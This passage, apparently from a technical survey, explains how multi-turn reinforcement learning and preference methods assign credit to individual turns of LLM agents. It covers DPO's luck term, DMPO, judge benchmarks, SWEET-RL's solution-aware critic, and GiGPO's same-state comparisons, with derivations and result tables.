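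ETO used the environment's reward to choose the winning trajectories. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning with Preference Human Feedback*, studied tasks that have preferences but no reward, and asked for a preference between two full conversations. They argue that labels on single turns can mislead. For example, a seller's very high opening price can look like a mistake even when it is part of a strategy that ends in a better sale.

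Their algorithm looks for a Nash equilibrium, a policy whose conversations are preferred at least half the time over those of any other policy. This goal does not require a hidden score for each conversation, so it still makes sense when preferences are circular. Shani and colleagues tested the method on a simulated teacher and student, basing preferences on a written definition of effective learning. It did better than methods trained on single turns. In a simulated car dealership, learning from comparisons alone worked about as well as learning from the sale price.

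### DPO and luck

ETO treats a trajectory as one long answer. In the DPO loss, it replaces the probability of an answer with the product of the probabilities of the agent's actions, and masks the tool results. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) works out when this is valid.

Let $s_t$ be everything the agent has seen before turn $t$, $a_t$ its action, and $R(\tau)$ the total reward of a run with $T$ turns. For a single answer, the best policy was the reference policy reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. The same holds at every turn of a longer task, with the expected value of the action in place of the reward:

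$$\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)\, e^{Q(s_t,a_t)/\beta}}{Z(s_t)}$$

Here $Q(s_t,a_t)$ is what the best policy can expect after taking action $a_t$. Let $V(s_t) = \beta \log Z(s_t)$, which turns out to be the value of the state before the action. Both $Q$ and $V$ count future reward minus the future penalty for moving away from the reference. Taking logarithms gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)$$

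At the last turn, $Q$ is simply $R(\tau)$. At earlier turns, it is the average value of the next state, $\mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t, a_t]$, taken over all the results the tool might return. Adding up the turns gives

$$\beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = R(\tau) - V(s_1) + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \Big( \mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t, a_t] - V(s_{t+1}) \Big)$$

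DPO compares this quantity between two runs. Both start from the same instructions, so $V(s_1)$ cancels, just as $Z(x)$ did for single answers, but the last sum generally does not. Each term in it is the value expected after an action minus the value of the state that actually followed, so the sum measures bad luck in the environment. It is guaranteed to be zero only if transitions are deterministic, meaning the same action in the same state always gives the same result.

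Suppose the shop's refund tool works 80 percent of the time, the reward is 1 if the customer gets the money and 0 otherwise, and the tool call is the only source of luck. The value just after the call is 1 or 0, and its expected value beforehand was 0.8. For a successful run, the right-hand side is $1 - V(s_1) + (0.8 - 1)$, or $0.8 - V(s_1)$. For a run that times out, it is $0 - V(s_1) + (0.8 - 0)$, which is the same, as it should be, because the agent acted equally well in both.

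DPO leaves out the luck term, so it trains a gap between the two runs when there should be none. If the runs are identical up to the tool's reply, the refund call cancels out of the loss and only the closing messages differ. Training then lowers the probability of the honest apology that followed the timeout, although no other message could have earned a reward. Training on more pairs of this kind would not correct the error.

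Xiong and colleagues avoided the problem by working on mathematics with a code interpreter, where the same code normally gives the same output. Their method raised a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model's score on GSM8K from 77.5 to 83.9 percent. They warn that the loss is biased for conversations with a person or another model. They suggest training a value model to estimate the luck term and correcting each comparison by that amount, but left this to future work. GRPO does not rely on the equation, so timeouts in MOSAIC only add noise to the reward.

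### DMPO's remedy

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, changed the penalty instead. DPO's penalty compares the policy's choices with the reference policy's choices in each state. Direct multi-turn preference optimization (DMPO) compares how often the two policies reach a state and take a given action there, counting later turns less. This frequency is the state-action occupancy measure, $d^\pi(s,a)$, and with it the best solution would satisfy

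$$r(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{d^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,a)} + \beta \log Z$$

$Z$ is now a single constant, where DPO over several turns has a different $Z(s)$ for every state. But a longer run adds up more copies of it, so Shi and colleagues also divide each run's total by its discounted length. The constant then cancels between the two runs. The resulting loss resembles DPO's, but it multiplies the log-ratio of each turn by a weight:

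$$\phi(t,T) = \frac{\gamma^t\,(1-\gamma^{T-t})}{1-\gamma^T}$$

where $t$ counts from 0 and $\gamma$ is the discount. In a run of ten turns with $\gamma = 0.9$, the first turn has weight 1, the sixth about 0.37 and the last about 0.06. Even as $\gamma$ approaches 1, the weights fall steadily from the first turn to the last, because an early action affects which states the agent reaches at every later turn.

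Because DMPO divides by length, it assumes that the judge compares average rewards per turn, so a long run with a high total can lose to a short one. It also assumes that the policy can reach the ideal state frequencies, which would make rewarding states more common. But no policy can make a payment service time out less often after the same call, so DMPO does not remove the problem of luck. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal solution may be unattainable and describe their loss as a good approximation.

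DMPO's gains in the experiments were modest. When the losing runs included repetitive or meaningless output, DMPO beat DPO in eight of ten comparisons, but the largest difference, on household tasks, favoured DPO (0.474 to 0.433). DMPO was less sensitive to long losing runs. With cleaner pairs, it scored 0.724 on familiar ScienceWorld tasks, compared with 0.685 for the DMPO team's rerun of ETO. But Song and colleagues had originally reported 73.8 out of 100 for ETO on those tasks, so DMPO's advantage may depend on the set-up. More recently, *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) applied DMPO to pairs of terminal runs ranked by automatic checks.

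### How often judges pick the better run

When the judge makes a mistake, MOSAIC's rewards are wrong too. To measure how common such mistakes are, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, built Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs of trajectories where the better trajectory in each pair is known. They collected attempts by several models at the same tasks with the same tools. About 70 percent of the trajectories are ordinary attempts, and the rest contain a planted fault, such as a claim that no tool result supports or a repeat of a call that has just failed. The team controlled for length and style so that a judge could not rely on them.

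A panel of LLM judges chose the winner of each pair, and a further comparison had to confirm each choice. Two people also judged 291 of the pairs. Their agreement with each other, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), ranged from 0.71 on planning to 0.86 on safety. This shows that people can judge such pairs consistently, but not how often the two agreed with the panel.

The table shows the percentage of pairs in which a judge picked the winner. Guessing would give 50.

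| Kind of task | Pairs | Qwen-Plus | GPT-5 | Best of 21 evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, one user message, easy | 144 | 84.6 | 83.9 | 84.6 |
| Planning, one user message, hard | 158 | 74.7 | 62.2 | 74.8 |
| Planning, several user messages, easy | 109 | 68.4 | 64.0 | 75.0 |
| Planning, several user messages, hard | 73 | 68.8 | 45.8 | 68.8 |
| Recovering from errors | 361 | 73.8 | 69.4 | 75.4 |
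| Refusing unsafe requests | 51 | 55.9 | 84.8 | 84.8 |
| Tools irrelevant or missing | 275 | 63.7 | 69.7 | 75.6 |
| Average of the seven rows | | 70.0 | 68.5 | 70.0 |

Qwen-Plus had the best average but did little better than chance on refusals, which matter most for MOSAIC. Across general LLM judges, accuracy on refusals ranged from 41 to 85 percent. There were 51 refusal pairs, so a single verdict shifts the score by about two points. The test did not include GPT-4o, MOSAIC's main judge.

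Judges made some systematic mistakes. They rewarded unnecessary tool calls, gave credit for retrying a failed call without changing it, and sometimes missed a safety violation at the end of a run that had otherwise gone well. A policy trained on these verdicts could learn to make unnecessary tool calls.

Length also affected judges' accuracy, which was fairly stable for inputs below 4,000 tokens but dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. The number of turns had a less regular effect, and LLM judges were more accurate on runs of 31 or more turns (65.8 percent) than on those of one to five (60.2 percent). The amount of text may matter more than the number of turns. A typical SWE-bench run has 131,000 tokens, far more than any trajectory in Plan-RewardBench, and a pairwise judge would have to read two such runs.

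An imperfect judge can still be useful. Wang and colleagues had judges choose among four attempts at each task in a version of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. Random choice scored 49.3, and always choosing the best attempt would have scored 61.5. Qwen-Plus, a judge with 70 percent accuracy, reached 55.1 and so achieved nearly half of the possible gain.

Building such tests usually takes a lot of labelling. *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) instead produces pairs of trajectories by steering an agent. A model writes hidden instructions that tell the agent to do badly, acceptably or well on one criterion, such as friendliness. The agent attempts the same customer-service task under two of these instructions, and the attempt with the instruction to do better is the intended winner. Two small models then discard pairs in which they do not detect the intended difference. This produced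 1,000 pairs for $23.63.

Steering alone was unreliable. In a sample of 150 pairs, the majority of three human annotators agreed with the intended winner in 73.3 percent of them. Agreement rose to 84.6 percent among the 104 pairs that passed both filters. Nearly all of this improvement came from the first filter, since the annotators agreed with the intended winner in eight of the ten pairs that only the second filter rejected.

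Chang and colleagues then had 25 models score every trajectory separately. The higher-scoring trajectory in each pair counted as the model's choice, and ties counted as errors. Accuracy ranged from 36.8 percent for Qwen3-4B to 85.1 percent for Claude Opus 5. The top result is close to the rate at which people agree with the labels, so the test cannot measure how much better a judge could be. Many errors were ties. Qwen3-4B gave both trajectories the same score in 57 percent of pairs. This supports MOSAIC's objection to coarse labels, but Claude Opus 5 tied on only 4 percent of pairs, so a capable judge with a fine scale may not need to compare trajectories directly.

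Models were less accurate at telling good runs from acceptable ones (63.4 percent) than acceptable runs from bad ones (73.2 percent). MOSAIC's judge may mostly be making the harder kind of comparison late in training, when all four runs come from a policy that has already improved.

Random errors weaken the reward without reversing it. Suppose one of four runs is better than the other three, which are equally good. A perfect judge would give it 3 points and the others 1 each. A judge that picks the better run 70 percent of the time would give it 2.1 points on average and the others 1.3. The gap shrinks from 2 points to 0.8, but over many groups the policy still learns in the right direction. A judge that consistently favours runs with needless tool calls would push the policy in the wrong direction, and more comparisons by the same judge would not help.

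## Comparing alternative turns with hidden information: SWEET-RL

DPO on pairs of whole runs, as in ETO, treats every turn of the losing run as a reason it lost. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also starts from pairs of whole runs, but uses them only to train a critic. The critic then ranks alternative versions of a single turn, and the policy learns from pairs of those versions. To rank them, the critic uses information the agent never sees, such as the finished solution to the task.

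### Working with a simulated person

The team, from Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, built ColBench, a benchmark in which an agent and a simulated person make something together. In the programming task, the person wants a Python function of up to 50 lines. The agent gets a short description and the function's name and inputs, but not details such as how to treat unusual cases. It can ask questions for up to ten exchanges before it submits code. An LLM with the reference code in its prompt plays the person and answers in plain language, without writing any code. The submission succeeds only if it passes all ten hidden tests.

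In the other task, the person wants a web page of about 100 lines of HTML. The agent writes a version each turn, and the simulated person compares the rendered page with a reference page and describes the differences. The reward is the similarity between images of the final page and the reference, as measured by CLIP, a model that represents images as lists of numbers. Zhou and colleagues also report a win rate, which is how often the agent's page is closer to the reference than GPT-4o's.

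The agent has to get the details from the conversation. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, solved 6.9 percent of the programming tasks when it had to write the code immediately and 22.4 percent when it could ask questions first. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 16.2 to 40.4 percent when it could ask questions.

Each task type has 10,000 training tasks, with 1,000 test tasks for programming and 500 for web pages. The training data is 15,000 programming conversations and 6,000 web page conversations, with the untrained Llama-3.1-8B as the agent. The method collects no further conversations, because new ones with real people would be expensive.

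### A critic that has read the solution

Let $o_t$ be the conversation before turn $t$, $a_t$ the agent's message, and $c$ the hidden information, here the reference code. The critic gives each turn a score $A_\theta(o_t, a_t, c)$, which is meant to estimate the turn's advantage. To train it, Zhou and colleagues take two logged runs of the same task, label the one with the higher reward $\tau^+$ and the other $\tau^-$, and apply the Bradley–Terry loss to the sums of the scores:

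$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_t A_\theta(o_t^+, a_t^+, c) - \beta \sum_t A_\theta(o_t^-, a_t^-, c)\Big)$$

A single pair of runs constrains only the difference between their total scores, and any division of that difference among the turns fits equally well. The critic therefore has to learn from many pairs which kinds of turn tend to appear in the better runs.

The critic is itself a language model, and its score compares the probability it gives to the message with the probability from a frozen copy of its starting point:

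$$A_\theta(o_t, a_t, c) = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l \mid o_t, a_t^{1:l-1}, c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^l \mid o_t, a_t^{1:l-1}, c)}$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens in the message and $a_t^l$ is token number $l$. With these scores, the loss is almost the same as DPO on whole runs. The differences are that the solution is in the prompt and that each turn's sum is divided by its length. The trained model could not work as the agent, since it expects to read the solution, so it serves only as a grader.

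Replacing total rewards with total advantages is exact only if the person's replies are deterministic, for the same reason that DPO over several turns leaves out a luck term. But in the sample dialogues, the simulated person states a 25 percent threshold in one run and is "not sure" about it in another. An agent that asked a good question may therefore lose the comparison because it got the second reply.

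### From sixteen candidates to one pair

For each turn in the logged conversations, the current policy writes 16 candidate messages without seeing the solution, and the critic scores them. The preferred message $a^+$ is drawn at random from the top-scoring half, and the rejected message $a^-$ from the bottom half. The policy then trains on these pairs using the standard DPO loss, with the conversation $o_t$ as the prompt. The hidden information $c$ does not appear in this loss, so the policy learns to write the better message from the conversation alone.

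Suppose a librarian asks for a function that computes late fees. The reference code charges 50 cents per working day, up to 10 dollars, but the description mentions neither the working days nor the limit. With four candidates for the first turn instead of 16, the critic might give these invented scores:

| Candidate | Score |
|---|---|
| A. "Is there a maximum fee?" | +0.12 |
| B. "Do weekends count as late days?" | +0.08 |
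| C. "Can you tell me more about what you want?" | −0.03 |
| D. Finished code that charges 50 cents for every day | −0.15 |

A score of +0.12 means that the critic gives each token of A about 13 percent more probability, on average, than its frozen copy does ($e^{0.12} \approx 1.13$). A and B form the top half. If B and C are drawn, training makes the question about weekends more likely relative to the vague one. The size of the score gap doesn't affect training, so a pair of A and D would count just as much. Without the division by $L$, candidate D would score −18 if it had 120 tokens, and length would outweigh every other difference.

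### What the hidden information adds

The table gives the main results, in percent. The last three models had no training on ColBench.

| Model | Programming tasks solved | Web pages, win rate against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 22.4 | 33.8 |
| Fine-tuned on successful runs | 28.2 | 38.6 |
| DPO on pairs of whole runs | 34.4 | 42.8 |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4 | 48.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 35.0 | 39.8 |
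| o1-mini | 30.3 | 47.2 |
| GPT-4o | 40.4 | 50.0 |

SWEET-RL beat DPO trained on whole runs by 6.0 points in programming and 5.4 points on web pages. Counting only sampling error from the choice of test tasks, the programming gap is nearly three standard errors and the web page gap is less than two, so the programming result is firmer. Training Llama-3.1-70B with SWEET-RL on the smaller model's conversations raised its success rate from 35.0 to 45.6 percent. DPO on whole runs raised it to 41.8 percent, while imitating the smaller model's successes lowered it to 31.9 percent.

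Changing one part of the critic at a time gave these results for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Critic | Programming tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full version | 40.4% |
| Score from a new output layer in place of the log-probability ratio | 36.2% |
| No access to the reference code | 31.2% |
| No division by message length | 3.6% |

Without the reference code, the method did worse than DPO on whole runs, so ranking single turns was not enough to produce the gain. The critic also had to know the answer. The form of the score mattered too. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a ratio of token probabilities makes better use of what the model learned in pre-training than a new output layer, which has to learn from limited data. The evidence for the ratio comes only from programming, because their web-page critic, which had to look at images, used a new output layer. When the score was not divided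 by length, the policy's messages kept getting shorter until it could hardly solve anything.

The critic also needs a fair amount of training data. With 3,000 training conversations, SWEET-RL solved 27.6 percent of the programming tasks, fewer than the 30.6 percent solved by DPO on whole runs. With 9,000, SWEET-RL solved 41.6 percent and DPO solved 30.9 percent.

In a more direct test of the critic, Zhou and colleagues left the policy untrained and had the critic choose among several candidates at each turn. This solved up to 44.3 percent of the tasks, though a deployed agent could not reach that score, because the critic is given the reference solution during the test. An untrained Llama-3.1-8B judge given the same solution did much worse, and its choices were often swayed by the length and format of a message.

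### Why the candidates share a history

All 16 candidate turns are written for the same conversation, so they have the same past, the same hidden code and the same policy to continue from there. Any error in the critic's score that depends only on the conversation so far shifts all 16 scores equally, so it cancels when they are compared. A simpler scheme would prefer the fourth turn of a winning run to the fourth turn of a losing run. The label would then partly reflect what happened earlier, because one librarian may have mentioned the fee limit by that turn and the other may not have.

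This meets the same-state condition in Zhang's definition of credit. In ColBench, the transcript is enough to recreate the state because the simulated person has access only to the reference and the conversation.

However, SWEET-RL does not carry out any of the 16 candidates. The survey treats a critic's score as a prediction until someone checks it against real continuations, and a fair comparison of two predictions can still be wrong. Skipping the continuations does save computation. Another weakness is that the candidates come from the current policy, while the conversations come from the untrained one. A policy that has learned to ask better questions will reach situations that rarely occur in the logged conversations.

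### Turns the agent could not have known to choose

If candidate D had happened to include a 10-dollar limit, a critic with the reference code could have recognized the match, even though the agent was only guessing. Rewarding such guesses might teach the agent to guess more often, even with a perfect critic.

In the version with two recent orders, refunding the newer one at once is right 60 percent of the time, and asking first succeeds 90 percent of the time. Suppose the critic is given which order was faulty. If it was the newer one, the refund is certain to work, while a question has a 10 percent chance of getting no reply, so the critic scores the refund higher. If it was the older one, the critic scores the question higher. The refund therefore wins 60 percent of the pairs, and DPO would favour it although it succeeds less often, because the pairs record only which action was better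 and not the margin, which is 0.1 when the refund wins and 0.9 when it loses.

SWEET-RL's results suggest that this risk did not dominate in ColBench, where access to the solution helped a great deal. The policy writes its candidates without seeing the code, so a function with several unstated details is hard to guess correctly. The risk is greater where one default is usually right.

One way to avoid the problem is to use the hidden information only in a baseline. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, keep the advantage from *T1*, the final reward minus a critic's prediction, but let the critic see the hidden information $z$ as well as the run so far, $h_t$:

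$$\hat{A}_t = R - V(h_t, z)$$

Suppose the shop's policy refunds immediately half the time and asks the other half. The critic predicts 0.95 when the newer order was faulty and 0.45 when the older one was. An immediate refund then has an advantage of +0.05 in the 60 percent of cases where the newer order was faulty and −0.45 in the other 40 percent, which averages −0.15. Asking averages +0.15. The hidden information changes how far each result is from the critic's prediction, but the reward still determines which action training favours.

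For this to hold, $z$ must not depend on the action being judged. It can include a reference solution or other runs in the group, but not the later part of the same run. Venkatraman and colleagues tested the idea on a 4-billion-parameter model. The gain over an ordinary critic was largest on Sudoku puzzles solved one cell per turn, where the critic was given the completed grid. They contrast their approach with training a policy to match a teacher given the answer, because the teacher may favour reasoning that the policy cannot reproduce without it. SWEET-RL's score is open to a similar objection, since it comes from the probabilities of a model with the solution in its prompt.

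Giving a critic hidden information can cause problems when data is scarce, even if the critic is used only as a baseline. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026), giving the critic the reference answers to mathematics problems made the training reward rise faster, but the score on the AIME 2025 competition peaked earlier, a sign of overfitting.

### CriticSearch and judging with hindsight

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CriticSearch*, did without training a critic. Their agent answers questions by searching Wikipedia up to four times. After each run, an untrained LLM reads the whole trajectory and the correct answer and marks every search "Good" or "Bad". If $r_t$ is 1 for a good search and 0 for a bad one, the turn's score is

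$$A_t^{\text{turn}} = \frac{r_t}{\sum_u r_u + \varepsilon}$$

where the sum runs over all turns $u$ of the run and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The final advantage is a quarter of this score plus three quarters of the usual GRPO advantage. Take a failed run with a GRPO advantage of −0.5 and three searches, two of them good. The good searches get 0.25 × 0.5 − 0.75 × 0.5 = −0.25, and the bad one gets −0.375. Training still pushes against the good searches, but less.

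With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy, the average share of exactly correct answers on four datasets rose from 35.3 percent with outcome rewards alone to 38.4 percent with a judge of the same size that saw the correct answer. When the judge saw the trajectory but not the correct answer, the average was 36.6 percent. Most of the difference between the two judge setups comes from one dataset, Bamboogle, where giving the judge the answer raised the score from 41.6 to 47.2. On the other three, it added only about half a point on average. A larger judge improved those three further but lowered the Bamboogle score to 40.8, so Bamboogle seems too noisy to show whether giving the judge the answer helps.

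Hidden information thus mattered much less here than in ColBench, possibly because the judge could still read what each search returned, which often shows whether the search was useful. SWEET-RL's critic, by contrast, scores a message before any reply arrives.

A judge that reads the replies can overrate a careless query that happened to find the right page. In a check on 20 trajectories, the best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with human labels about 80 percent of the time. Using the final result as the label for every turn gave the lowest agreement. The marks therefore resemble human judgment, but luck can also mislead people who read a finished run.

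Later designs limit the information the judge gets or the decisions it makes. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) includes a reviewer for customer-service agents that is given only the conversation, the shop's policy and the tool descriptions, the same information the agent had. In *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge picks which part of a run to focus on, but new continuations in the environment determine how much credit that part gets.

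### Without a reference solution or a simulated person

SWEET-RL needs a reference solution for every training task. Its programming tasks started from finished functions, which Llama-3.1-70B wrote along with their descriptions and tests. Most requests to an agent come without a known solution.

Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, score turns without one. They ask how much the reply to a turn changed what the agent did next:

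$$r_t = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{k=1}^{L} \Big( \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid h_t, u_t, y_{<k}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid h_t, \varnothing, y_{<k}) \Big)$$

Here $h_t$ is the conversation through turn $t$, $u_t$ is the reply, $y_1, \dots, y_L$ are the tokens of the agent's next message, $y_{<k}$ are those before token $k$, and $\varnothing$ is the placeholder text "No information found." Like SWEET-RL's score, this is an average log-probability ratio, but both probabilities come from the same model, given two prompts. The question gets a high score if the agent's next message is much more likely given the librarian's answer about weekends than given the placeholder.

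The method adds this score to an ordinary outcome reward and gives the score more weight when all the runs in a group have similar outcomes. On ColBench programming tasks, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate from 14.0 to 42.6 percent, compared with 35.2 percent for the best of three other RL methods. Without the outcome reward, the rate was 34.2 percent. These figures are not comparable with SWEET-RL's, because GPT-4o-mini played the person. The score has to be combined with the outcome reward because a misleading reply can change the agent's next message as much as a helpful one can. In ColBench, that reward still comes from tests of a known function.

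Both methods trained agents with simulated people. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a real collaborator might have only a general idea of the product, while their simulated one can look up every detail. In one sample dialogue, the simulated person mentions the "ground truth design". An agent trained this way may learn to ask precise technical questions that a real librarian could not answer.

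When Kong and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-4.1, to simulate the person at test time, their agent's average ColBench score rose slightly, from 0.480 to 0.502. So the agent does not depend on one simulator, but both simulators can read the reference.

Comparisons of simulated users with real people are less reassuring, although they concern testing customer-service agents, not training on ColBench. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 LLM simulators on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. The simulators inflated the agents' success rates and gave uniformly positive feedback where people expressed dissatisfaction. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found a more mixed pattern with participants in four countries. Simulated users overstated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated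 it on hard ones. Changing the LLM that played the user moved success rates by up to 9 points, more than SWEET-RL's lead over DPO on whole runs. The Qwen Team has used replies from real developers for its coding assistant, which avoids the need for a simulator, but these replies come without a reference solution for a critic to read.

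## Comparing actions taken from the same state: GiGPO

SWEET-RL generates 16 alternative messages for one point in a conversation and uses a trained critic to rank them. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, which needs neither a critic nor extra generated text. When an agent attempts the same task several times, its attempts often reach the same state and then continue differently. GiGPO compares the actions taken from that state by how well each attempt went afterward.

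### What a run-level advantage mixes in

GRPO compares the final rewards of a group of runs and gives every turn in a run the same advantage. If a household agent opens three empty cupboards, finds an egg and heats it as instructed, opening the cupboards gets as much credit as heating the egg. Over enough runs these errors average out, because pointless turns appear in failures as well as successes. But a group may contain only eight runs, each with dozens of turns, so a single update can make many unhelpful actions more likely or helpful ones less likely.

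Leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and suppose the group is large. The run-level advantage of a turn with action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ is then, on average,

$$Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_1) = \big[Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)\big] + \big[V(s_t) - V(s_1)\big]$$

where $Q(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward expected after the action, $V(s_t)$ the reward expected just before it, and $V(s_1)$ the reward expected at the start of the task. The first bracket is the turn's own advantage. The other is the change in the agent's prospects before the turn, for which earlier turns and luck were responsible. That part is the same for every action in $s_t$, so it favours none of them in the long run, but it adds noise to each update.

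As Zhang concludes, this noise does not grow by a fixed factor with length. Even if the variance grew in proportion to the number of turns, the standard deviation would be only ten times larger for 100 turns than for one.

### Two advantages for each turn

GiGPO runs the policy eight times on each task, always from the same starting state. It gives each run the usual group advantage, $A^{\text{run}}$. A program then searches all eight runs for states that occur more than once and collects the actions taken in each of them. For every action, it computes the return from that turn onward:

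$$R_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{k-t} r_k$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward at turn $k$, $T$ is the last turn, and $\gamma$ is the discount, which Feng and colleagues set to 0.95. The second advantage, $A^{\text{state}}$, is this return minus the average return of all the actions collected at the same state. The turn's total is

$$A_t = A^{\text{run}} + \omega A^{\text{state}}$$

with the weight $\omega$ set to 1. Feng and colleagues tried the method both with and without dividing each advantage by its group's standard deviation.

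In an example with four runs, the returns are 1, 1, 1 and 0, without discounting or division, and their average is 0.75. Only runs 3 and 4 reach state S, and the average return of those two runs is 0.5.

| Run | Return | Run-level advantage | Further advantage at S | Total at S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.25 | – | – |
| 2 | 1 | +0.25 | – | – |
| 3 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.5 | +0.75 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.5 | −1.25 |

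Runs that reach S do worse than average, so S looks like a poor position and run 3 gets extra credit for succeeding from there. A turn at a state that no other run reached keeps only its run-level advantage. The comparison at S uses only one run for each action, so if run 4 chose well at S and made its mistake five turns later, its good choice still gets −1.25.

Discounting matters when a single run visits a state twice. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a shopping agent opens the wrong product from a page of search results, goes back, opens the right one and buys it. In another run, the agent moves on to the next page of results and never finds the product. The agent makes all three clicks from the same page of results. Suppose a purchase earns 10, and the wrong click comes four turns before it and the right click two turns before it. The discounted returns are about 8.1 for the wrong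 product, 9.0 for the right one and 0 for the next page, and the advantages are +2.4, +3.3 and −5.7. The order is correct, but the wrong click still gets a positive advantage because the agent recovered from it. Without discounting, the wrong and right clicks would get the same advantage.

### Results on household tasks and shopping

Feng and colleagues tested GiGPO on ALFWorld, where an agent finds, cleans, heats and moves objects in a simulated home described in text, and on WebShop, a simulated shop with 1.1 million products. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 and compared GiGPO with GRPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older RL algorithm that trains a critic. All methods used the same training settings. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over three random seeds for the trained models.

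| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 4.1 | 5.2 | 14.8 | 7.8 |
| PPO with a critic | 54.4 | 51.5 | 80.4 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | 72.8 | 56.8 | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO, with division | 86.7 | 65.0 | 90.8 | 72.8 |
| GiGPO, without division | 86.1 | 67.4 | 90.2 | 75.2 |

Without division, GiGPO scored 9.1 to 13.3 points higher than GRPO, with standard deviations across seeds of about 2 to 5 points. On small Sokoban puzzles shown as images, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, a 3-billion-parameter vision model solved 81.0 percent after training with GiGPO and 67.1 percent after training with GRPO.

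GiGPO adds little computation because it reuses runs that GRPO would generate anyway. Finding repeated states and computing the second advantage took 0.54 seconds per training iteration, on top of 362.83 seconds for everything else. This is an increase of about 0.15 percent. Feng and colleagues report less than 0.002 percent, apparently because they read a fraction as a percentage.

Both environments suit the method because a home has a limited number of places to visit and a shop has a limited number of pages. Early in training on ALFWorld, the weak policy kept returning to the same places, so more than a fifth of the groups had ten or more members even though there were only eight runs. Repeats are likely to be much rarer in software repair, where the agent keeps changing files and test output varies. If no state recurs, GiGPO becomes ordinary GRPO.

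### The same page with a different past

Matching can also group situations that only look alike. In a WebShop run that Feng and colleagues print in full, the agent opens a shirt's page, selects blue, selects size xx-large and clicks "Buy Now". The page's text does not change when the agent selects these options. If the program matches states by this text, it groups buying the correct shirt with buying before choosing a colour or size. The agent can tell these situations apart because its prompt includes its last two actions.

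He, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, measured how often turns with the same current state also share earlier states. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, 97 percent of turns had a match for the current state, but only 75 percent had a match that also shared the previous state, and 52 percent had one that shared the previous two. On WebShop, the figures were 92, 64 and 44 percent. Using only the strictest matches would leave small groups with noisy averages, and He and colleagues report that an attempt to train this way failed.

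HGPO computes an advantage at each depth of shared history and averages these advantages, giving more weight to deeper matches. For an agent that remembers two past steps, it raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate from GiGPO's 90.2 to 92.8 percent on ALFWorld and from 66.5 to 71.5 percent on WebShop. The 7-billion-parameter model gained less, at 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of comparison, and a group with only one member or with equal returns also contributes nothing there.

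The two studies differ on whether the run-level advantage helps. Feng and colleagues found that removing it from GiGPO lowered success substantially. HGPO omits it, and when He and colleagues added it, ALFWorld success fell from 92.8 to 88.2 percent, while WebShop success rose from 71.5 to 76.8 percent. With a memory of four steps, adding it lowered success on both benchmarks. Run-level advantages may help less once the comparisons between turns are good, but the WebShop gain makes this uncertain.

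### ProxMO: similar states in place of identical ones

*Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addresses turns that have no exact match. It reports that 30 to 36 percent of turns on ALFWorld have none, while He and colleagues' figures imply only 3 percent. The figures may differ because one study counts groups and the other counts turns. Feng and colleagues found that just under 35 percent of groups had a single member. Since large groups contain many turns, these single-member groups may hold only a few percent of all turns.

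Their method, ProxMO, compares each turn with a weighted average of returns from the other runs as well as its own:

$$A^{\text{state}}_i = R_i - \sum_j w_{ij} R_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\text{sim}(s_i,s_j)/0.1}}{\sum_k e^{\text{sim}(s_i,s_k)/0.1}}$$

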